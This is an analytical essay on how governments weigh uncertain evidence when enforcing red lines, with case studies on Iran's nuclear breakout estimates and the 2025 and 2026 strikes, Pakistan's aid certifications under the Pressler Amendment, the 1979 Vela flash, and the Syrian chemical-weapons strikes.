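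This dispute was partly about whether to count enrichment plants or enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association thinks the strikes probably left the plants at Natanz and Fordow unable to operate, which gives some support to Trump's word. But most of the 60 per cent uranium probably survived in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly told Congress that the tunnels were too deep for the largest American bunker-buster, so the United States had hit only the entrances. Iran would need only a small plant to enrich that uranium to weapons grade.

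American intelligence agencies later estimated a longer setback than the first DIA report had. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, which summarised a Reuters story, the agencies thought before the war that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year.

The strikes also made any future estimate less reliable. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That is enough for nine bombs if the enrichment plant works as in the table, or ten if it wastes almost no uranium-235. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then. Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June. They were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

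### The claims before the 2026 war

On 19 February 2026, Trump gave Iran ten days to reach a nuclear deal. Two days later his envoy, Steve Witkoff, said on Fox News that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, asked specialists how that could be true eight months after the programme was supposedly obliterated.

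Brendan Green, a nuclear strategist at the University of Cincinnati, replied that a week was a reasonable estimate if Iran still had both the uranium and enough centrifuges, but he did not know whether it did. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute thought the claim was probably calculated from the centrifuges Iran had run in the past. As far as he knew, Iran was now running none, although he was fairly sure it had some hidden. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had no access to its uranium, no machines to enrich it and no weapons programme.

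Witkoff had turned a conditional estimate into a statement about the present. To illustrate with invented odds, if there was a one-in-five chance that Iran could reach its uranium and, independently, an even chance that it had enough working centrifuges, the chance that it was a week away was only one in ten. Nobody outside Iran could check the real odds.

Specialists also disagreed about what satellites showed, and a truck at a tunnel entrance could fit any of their accounts. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS told Sherman that two of the three bombed sites seemed to have resumed operations. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, saw no sign that Iran was rebuilding its weapons programme and described it as "essentially on hold". The Arms Control Association thought Iran might be cleaning up or stabilising damaged sites.

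Witkoff was also worried about Iran's stock of fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, which he said could only serve to bring Iran closer to weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* objected that Iran would first have to turn the roughly 45 kg of fuel back into gas. If the 45 kg is uranium enriched to 20 per cent, a common level for research reactors, it contains 9 kg of uranium-235, about a third of what the IAEA counts as a bomb's worth.

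The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after a round of talks in Geneva and just before technical meetings planned for the following week. Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild" its nuclear programme. On 4 March he told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, according to Time (2026). Witkoff had spoken only of Iran having the uranium for a bomb, not the bomb itself. When CNN asked Grossi whether Iran had been days or weeks from building one, he said "no".

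American intelligence chiefs did not clearly support the president either. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard stated that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability, but she left that sentence out when she spoke. In the spoken version, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Both statements could be true, since a country can clear rubble without installing centrifuges, but they leave very different impressions.

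Under questioning, Gabbard stood by the written version, said she had cut it to save time, and added that Iran still intended to rebuild. At the same hearing, Jewish Insider (2026) reports, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said Iran was continuing its nuclear development. Gabbard also said that only the president could determine what was an imminent threat, and repeated this to a House member the next day, according to ABC News. If she was right, no intelligence assessment could show that a president had been wrong about whether a threat was imminent.

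### What inspectors know now

Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported in May that, after two months of war, American analysts still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, as they had the previous summer. Some officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argued that the threat had nonetheless shrunk, because Iran had lost air defences that protected its nuclear sites.

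In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it requires Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. By the table's figures, diluting it from 60 to 5 per cent would raise the work needed for a bomb from 62 SWU to about 1,070. A 5,000-SWU plant would then need 11 weeks instead of 4.5 days. But the ceasefire collapsed in July, and Iran's security chief has since repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

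The IAEA's latest figure for Iran's uranium stock still dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency could not establish the stock's present size, composition or location. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a confidential report of 13 November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant, which was undeclared until 2025, is or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only site the agency's inspectors visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

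Nobody can now calculate Iran's breakout time from verified figures. Analysts can still estimate it, but they have to guess how much uranium Iran can reach and how many centrifuges it has. Meanwhile, the US and Iran are negotiating quietly, and Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reports signs from Trump that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting.

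### Years of waiting, then two attacks

By 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, far below the one-year line that the Trump administration drew in 2019. Neither Trump in his first term nor President Biden used force over it. Doubt about the calculation cannot be the reason, because Iran had plainly crossed the line.

Doubt about whether Iran was building a bomb also gave them more room not to act. Because American intelligence thought Iran had stopped working on a weapon, they did not have to treat a one-week breakout time as an emergency. This reasoning was convenient, but later events supported it. As far as anyone has shown, Iran spent the next three years within about a week of having the material for a bomb and never produced it.

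Breakout time was about a week in 2022, one or two weeks in July 2024 and about a week again in May 2025, so it does not explain why Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 rather than earlier. Once Iran had 49 kg of 60 per cent uranium, adding more barely changed the time to a first bomb but increased the number of bombs Iran could make. This stock tripled from 142 kg to 441 kg in the year before the attack.

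Attacking Iran had also become less dangerous. Noronha wrote in August 2024 that Iran's leaders relied on Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, to deter an attack, and would struggle to retaliate if Israel badly weakened the group. Israel did so that autumn. This lowered K in the threshold formula, while the evidence about Iran's intentions stayed in dispute.

A government that wants to wait can ask for evidence that Iran is building a bomb, while one that wants to strike can point out that Iran could make the material quickly. In May 2025 it was doubtful that Iran was building a bomb but nearly certain that it could make the material quickly. The two governments can apply the same strict standard of proof and reach opposite decisions, because each uses p in the formula for the probability of a different claim.

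By February 2026 even the second claim was doubtful, but Trump attacked anyway. There were no inspectors at the bombed sites, so nobody could prove Witkoff right or wrong. A cautious government might have waited because of that uncertainty, given the harm false alarms had done in Iraq. Waiting for the next week's talks would also have risked little if Iran could not reach its uranium.

The nuclear claims may not have been the main reason for the 2026 attack. Rubio said that Israel was going to strike regardless and that Iran would then have hit American forces. An unnamed official told reporters that the short-term threat came from Iran's conventional missiles. Grossi said that the attackers had not struck any nuclear facilities by 2 March. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, uses these statements to argue that Trump knew there was no immediate nuclear danger. The statements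 at least suggest that the disputed estimate did more to justify the attack than to cause it.

### Lebovic's objection

Lebovic compares three places to draw a line against a nuclear programme. A nuclear test is the clearest, but by then a country may already have hidden enough material for several bombs. Having enough material for one bomb is an earlier line, but some countries have that much without wanting weapons. Hawks prefer a line at early signs of bad faith, such as a refusal to accept inspections, which leaves the most time to act but carries the greatest risk of error.

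Iran's enrichment shows that a clear red line can achieve little. Noronha observed in 2024 that Iran could stockpile more uranium enriched to 60 per cent without much risk of attack, but that starting to produce 90 per cent uranium would be riskier. The 90 per cent threshold was an informal line that inspectors could check, and Iran seems to have respected it. But 60 per cent uranium can be enriched to weapons grade in less than a week, so Iran gave up little by stopping there.

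Lebovic argues that a rival's aims matter more than technical indicators, and cites Japan and South Korea as examples. Both have more advanced nuclear industries than Iran, yet few governments threaten them, because few think they want to attack anyone. People who believe that Iran wants a bomb only as a last resort prefer a distant line, and people who believe it would use one prefer a close line. Because they disagree about Iran's aims, more precise centrifuge counts would not settle their argument.

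This describes the quarrels of 2025 well, since the DIA's figure was never the main point in dispute. But a line based on Iran's aims would be even harder to enforce by agreement. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but outsiders could not check the secret intelligence behind judgments about Khamenei's intentions. Gabbard's testimony was such a judgment, and Trump dismissed it.

Technical limits are more useful as part of an agreement that gives inspectors access than as a trigger for war. Lebovic warned in 2016 that an attack would make Iran less willing to admit inspectors, because their findings could help an attacker choose its next targets. Iran's refusal since June 2025 fits that prediction, but a government hiding a weapons programme would also refuse.

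## What happens when a finding would trigger a penalty by law?

In the cases of Syria and Iran, American presidents could accept that a rival had crossed a line and still choose what to do about it. The US Congress has sometimes tried to remove that choice by passing laws that stop American aid if the government makes a particular finding. Officials who want to continue the aid then have a reason to avoid the finding. Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s and a suspected nuclear test in 1979 show how this incentive can affect what a government is willing to conclude.

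### The 5 per cent limit

The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that started enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under this law in 1979, after his administration discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to pass aid to the Afghan resistance. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown telling the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in January 1980 that the United States would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being". In 1981 Congress agreed to waive the law for Pakistan for five years, provided Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon. An aid programme worth $3.2 billion followed, according to MERIP's *Pakistan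 After Reagan* (1988).

President Reagan still set limits in December 1982, when he told Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or extract plutonium outside them. He left out uranium enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking at Kahuta, so his red line was incomplete in Altman's sense.

Zia had told the US ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a level suitable for reactor fuel. In 1984, American officials tried to get that promise in writing, with a warning attached. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a dispute over how strong to make the warning. The Pentagon preferred to say that a breach would have "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat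 to end aid. He argued that vaguer wording might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began "in effect to stockpile nuclear weapons".

Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 was closer to the Pentagon's version. He wrote that enrichment above 5 per cent "would have the same significance" and the same implications for the security relationship as the activities he had already warned against, but he did not mention ending aid. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, and ignored the 5 per cent limit. Four months later the administration notified Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

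### What it means to possess a bomb

In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others tried to require the president to certify, before any further aid, that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. Reagan could hardly have certified that, because in 1982 his envoy had shown Zia drawings of weapon designs that American intelligence had obtained, and Secretary of State George Shultz had written of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

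The White House and its supporters in Congress secured a weaker test, the Pressler Amendment. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan acquiring one. Without the certification, the aid had to stop.

The word "possess" was open to interpretation, as "introduce" had been in the 1968 talks with Israel. A country might have a workable design, enough weapons-grade uranium and all the other parts, but keep them in separate buildings. Whether it possessed a device would then depend on whether the unassembled parts counted as one.

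The rest of the certification was a forecast, and an official could honestly believe it even knowing that Pakistan wanted a bomb. In September 1985 CIA analysts predicted that if Washington cut off aid, Zia would speed up nuclear work and help the Afghan resistance less. If they were right, the penalty would hurt the American war effort in Afghanistan and bring the Pakistani bomb closer.

### Five certifications and a refusal

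Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1989. In December 1985 the DIA circulated a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The DIA had received similar reports and was trying to confirm this one. The claim gave good reason for doubt, because the best technical estimate in mid-1984 was that Pakistan could not make enough material for a weapon for at least two years.

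That argument was weaker by June 1986, when Adelman told the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again". Adelman thought this created serious problems for the certification and wanted to make Zia choose between aid and enrichment. In a briefing book the following month, the State Department acknowledged that Kahuta, at full capacity, could supply several devices a year, but assessed that Pakistan "does not possess a device". Both statements could be true if only a finished device counted, and Reagan certified Pakistan that autumn.

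The evidence of a weapons programme was even stronger in 1987. In July, customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. In August, a senior American diplomat told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Zia laughed it off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

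Shultz advised Reagan to certify Pakistan anyway. Adelman suggested waiting, to make Zia worry about his aid. On 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan told Congress he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" (Reagan, 1987, *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*).

Reagan certified Pakistan again in November 1988, which, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*, cleared the way for $621 million in aid. Bush (1989) repeated the certification on 5 October 1989 in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, using a single sentence that closely follows the words of the law. Officials later said in interviews that they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines.

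A year later, Bush would not certify. As Pressler (1995) told the Senate, this meant Pakistan could not receive 28 F-16s it had ordered, and it still had not received them five years later.

The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Washington had less need of Pakistan. But Bush had certified Pakistan eight months after they left, while both countries were still supporting the rebels fighting the communist government in Kabul. Pressure in Congress had also grown. At a House hearing on 2 October 1990, Representative Stephen Solarz complained that the United States kept warning Pakistan and then failing to act, as Jaspersen (1990) reported in *U.S. Aid to Pakistan Jeopardized by Nuclear Weapons*. The timing suggests that Washington acted partly because cutting off aid had become less damaging to its interests, but new intelligence may also have played a part.

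### Did the Afghan war bend the certifications?

The declassified papers show a strong motive for avoiding a finding. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme, they could not certify the country. In April 1987 Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy warned that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". Zia had made that pledge several times, and it probably describes the limit in force better than the word "possess" does. Pakistan could do much in secret as long as it did nothing that forced Reagan to admit it publicly.

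Officials also reversed the burden of proof. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify that Pakistan did not have a bomb, so serious doubt should have stopped the aid. A president who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Pakistan had one could truthfully say that nobody had proved it, but he could hardly certify that Pakistan had none. The administration seems to have decided it could certify as long as nobody had proved that Pakistan had a finished bomb. Analysts on Iraq later made the reverse mistake when they required evidence that weapons did not exist.

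The papers show that the administration relied on the narrowest reading of the law while its own officials believed that Zia was lying. They do not prove that Reagan's certifications were false. No published document shows that American intelligence had concluded, when he signed any of them, that Pakistan had an assembled device. Stronger evidence may yet appear, because the State Department was still clearing its official volumes on South Asia and Afghanistan for those years, according to its list for the Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989).

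Its handling of another law supports this interpretation. The Solarz Amendment of August 1985 cut off aid to any country that illegally sought American goods for a bomb, but it let the president waive the penalty on security grounds. State Department lawyers wanted Reagan to be able to wait until Pervez's trial ended. Solarz replied that Congress meant the president to act on a "preponderance of the evidence", a much lower standard than a criminal court's. After the conviction, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the smuggling network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the amendment and waived the penalty.

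The administration could therefore accept the evidence of smuggling and continue the aid. But the Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so under that law the aid depended entirely on what the president was willing to say about the bomb.

### A double flash in the southern ocean

On 22 September 1979 Vela 6911, an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light of the kind a nuclear explosion in the air normally produces. The fireball of such an explosion shines intensely for about a thousandth of a second, until the shock wave makes the air around it opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave spreads and cools, the air clears and the light returns in a longer pulse. The satellite's two optical sensors, called bhangmeters, recorded brightness over time so that analysts could look for this pattern. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, no known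 natural event produces it, and every other double flash detected by a Vela satellite turned out to be a real test.

The satellite could not locate the flash within its field of view. Analysts ruled out the areas in view of other satellites, which left a region about 3,000 miles across that included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica, according to the National Security Archive (2006). Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

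The CIA asked three scientists to examine the signal, and they found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. One was the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalls saying that it was too soon to tell but that, if he had to bet, he would bet two to one on an explosion.

But the readings from the satellite's two light sensors did not match in the expected way during the second pulse, as Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. When two sensors watch the same distant light, their readings should rise and fall together, even if one sensor is more sensitive. If both respond in proportion to the light's intensity, plotting one reading against the other gives a straight line. A small object close to the satellite could cause a mismatch, because it might reflect more sunlight into one sensor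 than the other. The satellite was also more than two years past its design life.

### The Ruina panel

In late October Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. They reported in the spring of 1980 that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event". They thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off particles that reflected sunlight. One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, called this a "scotch verdict", meaning that the case for a nuclear explosion was not proven.

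Many government experts disagreed with the panel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) lists dissenters at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, the Naval Research Laboratory and the intelligence agencies. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director at the time, later said he had never taken the panel seriously. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called its report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Carter wrote in February 1980 of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test.

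A finding against Israel would have been very damaging for Carter, who had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months before the flash. Washington avoided acknowledging that Israel had a nuclear programme, and American law at the time required aid cut-offs for certain nuclear activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*. Burr and Cohen think that imposing sanctions on Israel would have been a "political catastrophe".

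South Africa was an easier country to punish, but Carter was trying to persuade it to join the NPT. In January 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance supported sanctions if those talks failed. A finding that a test had taken place would have increased pressure for sanctions without showing which country to punish.

### Were the scientists' doubts sincere?

Critics fault the panel partly for how it began. The journalist Seymour Hersh, cited by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, claimed that officials suggested a panel before anyone had noticed a problem with the signal. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalled a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation "would be destroyed" if he kept calling the flash a test. Press also restricted the panel to technical questions, which excluded much of what might have made an Israeli or South African test more plausible, such as the countries'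 motives and past cooperation.

Garwin defends his colleagues convincingly. He saw no sign of pressure and wrote that the members he knew well would have resigned before slanting their findings. By his account, he changed his mind because months of searching produced no good confirmation, and because the panel had seen many of the satellites' unexplained signals, which it called "zoo events". Air-sampling flights had found no fallout, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm.

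He also found errors in the case for a test. A DIA representative had used a method that would have treated any random data as evidence of an explosion. A Los Alamos scientist who cited a disturbance in the upper atmosphere had misread how the disturbance's direction should affect the timing at two detectors.

Ruina's own behaviour also supports Garwin. In early 1980 a visiting Israeli missile expert apparently hinted to him that Israel was involved. According to Hersh, Ruina told ACDA about this even though it contradicted his panel's tentative conclusion, and officials there dismissed it.

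One panel member told the magazine *Science* that the group first put the odds at four to one in favour of an explosion and ended up at four to one against. To justify that change, the new information had to be 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. The absence of fallout could justify only part of the change, because debris from a small explosion over a stormy ocean is easy to miss. The sensor mismatch probably had to justify much of the rest, so whether the panel was right to change its odds depended heavily on how rarely a real explosion could produce such a mismatch.

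### Later evidence of a test

More evidence for an explosion appeared after the panel reached its conclusion. The Naval Research Laboratory studied recordings from underwater microphones and traced a sound to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Varona said the signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". In a second paper, which Garwin excerpts, De Geer and Wright report that all three microphones picked up the sound at times consistent with the flash.

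De Geer and Wright also re-examined reports of iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Panofsky had mocked the laboratory's detector as unshielded, but they say he had confused it with a different instrument in the same building. When the laboratory measured the samples again in August 1980, the signal had gone, as expected for iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

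The Navy's scientists sent their long report to the White House on 30 June 1980, after the panel had finished its own. Garwin wrote in 2019 that he wished the panel had been able to use it. But he still thought that odds of four to one against an explosion were reasonable, and he warned that acoustic evidence can mislead. He had served on a committee that re-examined police recordings thought to contain the shots that killed President Kennedy, and the committee found that they did not.

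The Navy's report was still classified when Garwin wrote, so outsiders could not check its most important calculations. Burr and Cohen believe there was a test. The later evidence makes one more likely than the panel thought, but it does not show that the scientists were dishonest in 1980, when they had less evidence.

Politics probably mattered more in how the administration handled their doubts. In January 1980 senior officials agreed that "we don't know what happened, and must proceed in policy terms accordingly". Carter did not have to punish anyone as long as nobody made a positive finding, so he did not need the panel to rule out an explosion.

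### How an automatic penalty raises the standard of proof

The threshold formula shows how a law that requires a penalty after a finding can backfire by making the finding less likely. Suppose a government would normally announce a crossing once it thought one more likely than not. Congress then requires a penalty with a threshold of 87.5 per cent, like the strike in the earlier examples. Announcing a crossing now triggers the penalty, so an official who wants to avoid doing more harm than good will wait until they are 87.5 per cent sure. If the accused is an ally who is essential to a war, K may be so high that no evidence is strong enough.

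Officials find it harder to avoid a finding when the violation is public. Pakistan did not test a bomb while American aid was flowing, although it had other reasons for restraint, including the risk of provoking India. If it had tested one openly, no interpretation of "possess" could have saved the aid. An automatic penalty therefore deters open violations better than hidden ones, and gives a violator a reason to stop just short of a public act.

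The Pressler Amendment eventually ended the aid. Because Bush had to sign a certification every year, he could not let the question drop, and he could stop the aid in 1990 simply by not signing. With complete discretion, he might have kept postponing the decision. The law did not make the penalty certain in the 1980s, but it kept the penalty available until the United States had less to lose by using it.

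A waiver weakens the threat but makes it easier to admit the facts, as Reagan did in the Pervez case. Representative James Leach objected in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested a milder penalty, such as a partial cut in aid. This would have fewer drawbacks and so take less evidence to justify, but it would probably also achieve less, which would raise the evidence needed again.

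## Was doubt the cause of inaction or a cover for it?

When a government leaves the crossing of a red line unpunished and blames weak evidence, it may be telling the truth, and its leaders would have acted if they had been surer. Or they may have decided against acting for another reason, such as the risk of war or the need to keep an ally, and used doubt as a respectable explanation. Officials tend to say much the same thing in both cases.

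Roberts suspected that America's friends and allies used doubt as a cover. He thought they must find it "more convenient to argue" with Washington about evidence than to join in punishing a violator. These governments had usually made no threat themselves. A government that has drawn a red line has even more reason to argue, because once it accepts the evidence it must either act or visibly back down. Roberts also noticed that governments worry most about cheating near home. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Distance made the violations less dangerous to them without weakening the evidence.

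Altman and Miller warn that when a rival violates a weak red line, the weakness may not be the reason. Similarly, a government that has doubts may stay out for other reasons. But a strong motive for staying out does not prove that its doubts were insincere.

Sometimes both explanations are true. Take the earlier example of the enforcement threshold, with a gain of 10 if the accused is guilty and a harm of 6 if the accused is innocent. Suppose the government is 40 per cent sure of guilt and acting would bring a further loss of 12 either way. Even with perfect evidence, the government would not strike, because the loss would exceed the gain. It would not strike if the loss fell to 2 either, because it would still need to be 50 per cent sure. Officials who blame the evidence are therefore giving one of two reasons, each of which was enough to prevent a strike.

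### Four tests

Nobody can rerun a crisis with better evidence, but a government's conduct gives some clues about what held it back.

One clue is whether the government looked for the evidence it said it lacked. A leader who wants to act but is unsure has reason to press for inspections, ask allies for samples and set a deadline for an answer, while one who wants an excuse has reason to leave the question open. But an inquiry is only weak evidence of real doubt, because a leader who wants an excuse can also open one to delay a decision.

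It also helps to check whether officials changed their standard of proof when the drawbacks of acting changed. Some change is reasonable, since a more dangerous response should require stronger evidence. But if officials present their standard as a rule about evidence, then drop it once action becomes easier or more attractive, the rule was probably not what had restrained them.

The most informative test is what a government does once proof arrives. It is not conclusive, because even a government whose doubt was sincere may do nothing if the best moment to act has passed. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a government does nothing after getting proof in three cases out of ten if its doubt was sincere, and in nine out of ten if its doubt was a cover. Inaction after proof would then make it 75 per cent likely that the doubt was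 a cover.

Finally, another government may have acted on the same evidence. If so, that government found the evidence good enough, but the two governments may have had very different things to gain and lose.

Cases in which a government used force show how much proof it needs when it wants to act. The United States, for example, struck Syria over chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

### Khan Shaykhun

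On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. President Trump had been concentrating on Islamic State and, according to Verdict, seemed content to leave Assad in power. After the attack, he said it had changed his "attitude toward Syria and Assad very much". When an American-led effort at the United Nations failed, he ordered a strike, and less than three days after the attack two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which US intelligence believed the attacking aircraft had flown.

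No international body had made a finding by then. The OPCW's fact-finding mission confirmed the use of sarin or a similar substance at the end of June, and the joint UN-OPCW panel blamed the Syrian government in October. Neither sent investigators into the town, because it was too dangerous. The White House published a short summary of its own evidence on 11 April, after the strike. Russia said instead that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemicals. Theodore Postol, who had questioned the range of the Ghouta rockets, disputed the White House's account of the crater.

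In April 2013, American officials demanded airtight proof. Four years later, the United States struck within three days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, relying on intelligence assessments, videos and medical evidence from victims taken to Turkey. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the small attacks of spring 2013 had left much less evidence than Khan Shaykhun did. The Ghouta attack of August 2013 is a fairer comparison. It killed far more people, and the Obama administration did not strike even though it had high confidence in its evidence.

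Trump's decision shows that a government could get enough evidence in Syria to satisfy itself without inspectors at the site, which makes it harder to argue that the war was too chaotic for any red line to be enforceable. The decision cannot show that Obama's officials were insincere, because a different president may have a different standard of proof.

Trump also limited the risks of acting. He hit one airbase on one night and warned Russia beforehand so that its personnel could stay clear. Verdict notes that his administration gave several policy reasons for the strike, including a "vital national security interest", but never a legal one. Trump also avoided a vote in Congress like the one Obama had been about to lose in 2013, so his evidence did not need to persuade legislators.

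### Douma

On 7 April 2018, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a besieged rebel-held town near Damascus, many of them in a single block of flats. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. OPCW inspectors were just arriving in Damascus and did not reach the scene of the attack until 21 April.

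The three governments did not know exactly what gas had killed the victims. On 12 April, Defense Secretary Mattis told a House committee that he believed there had been a chemical attack but was still looking for the actual evidence. When he announced the strikes the next day, he said he was very confident that Syria had used chlorine and that he had not ruled out sarin. France acknowledged in its published assessment that its own laboratories had not analysed any samples.

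President Macron's conduct is a good test of whether his standard of proof was fixed. In February he said he would strike as soon as his agencies established that Syria had used banned chemical weapons against civilians. On 12 April he announced that he had proof. The evidence from Douma was much stronger than the February reports, since videos showed rows of bodies inside a building with a gas cylinder on its roof. But France still had no laboratory results of its own, so it cannot have been waiting for those in February.

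Western governments also had an excuse to delay in 2018, because inspectors were on their way to the site. Members of the British parliament had objected in 2013 that the government would not wait for UN inspectors, but in 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined the strikes without holding a vote first. Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out German participation beforehand, but she did not question the evidence and afterwards called the strikes necessary and appropriate. A government that has not threatened force can openly stay out without claiming to doubt the facts.

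The inspectors later supported the claim Mattis had been surest about, that chlorine was used. In July 2018 the OPCW reported that it had found no nerve agent. In March 2019 its fact-finding mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The OPCW's attribution team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023.

Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organisation reached its conclusion. In an engineering assessment that leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson argued that the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other inspector complained in June 2018 that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He said it did not make clear how small the traces of chlorinated compounds were and left out a discussion of why the victims' symptoms did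 not seem to fit chlorine. If both men were right, the rebels might have staged the attack, in which case there was no crossing to punish.

In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson had never belonged to the fact-finding mission and that the other inspector had left before it did most of its work. He also said that three outside experts had separately analysed the cylinders and supported the mission's conclusions. The inspectors' defenders, including a former director-general, José Bustani, wanted the OPCW to let the two men present their technical case to its scientists. They had a point, because an inspector's job title has little bearing on whether his calculations are right.

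The attribution team's 2023 report is a better answer. The team rejected the possibility of staging after commissioning new studies of the cylinders and the building. It concluded that one cylinder burst on impact and released chlorine so fast, and in such high concentrations, that it killed 43 identified people. That would explain why the victims collapsed more quickly than in a typical chlorine attack. Some critics remain unpersuaded, but the evidence for a chlorine attack from the air is now much stronger than the evidence for staging.

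None of this was available when the missiles were launched. The three governments acted on high confidence, before the inspectors' visit and without knowing whether the attack had involved sarin. They had at least as much doubt as the Obama administration had about Ghouta. They had not used force over hundreds of other alleged chlorine attacks, some of which an international panel had already confirmed. The number of deaths at Douma and the suspicion of sarin explain the difference better than the quality of the proof does.

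### Al Kibar

The Syrian reactor at Al Kibar is the best example of a case where doubt really did cause restraint. President Bush declined to bomb it in 2007 because his intelligence agencies, though confident that it was a reactor, had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

The administration looked for better evidence by setting up its two rival teams of analysts. When Prime Minister Olmert pressed him to attack, Bush kept to his standard of evidence and proposed exposing the reactor publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it. He is unlikely to have offered to publicise the problem if he had only wanted to avoid it.

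We cannot tell what Bush would have done with proof of a weapons programme, because Israel bombed the building in September 2007. When Washington published its evidence the following April, intelligence officials still had low confidence that such a programme existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, as the Americans had already accepted, but it did not settle whether there was a weapons programme, which was the deciding question for Bush.

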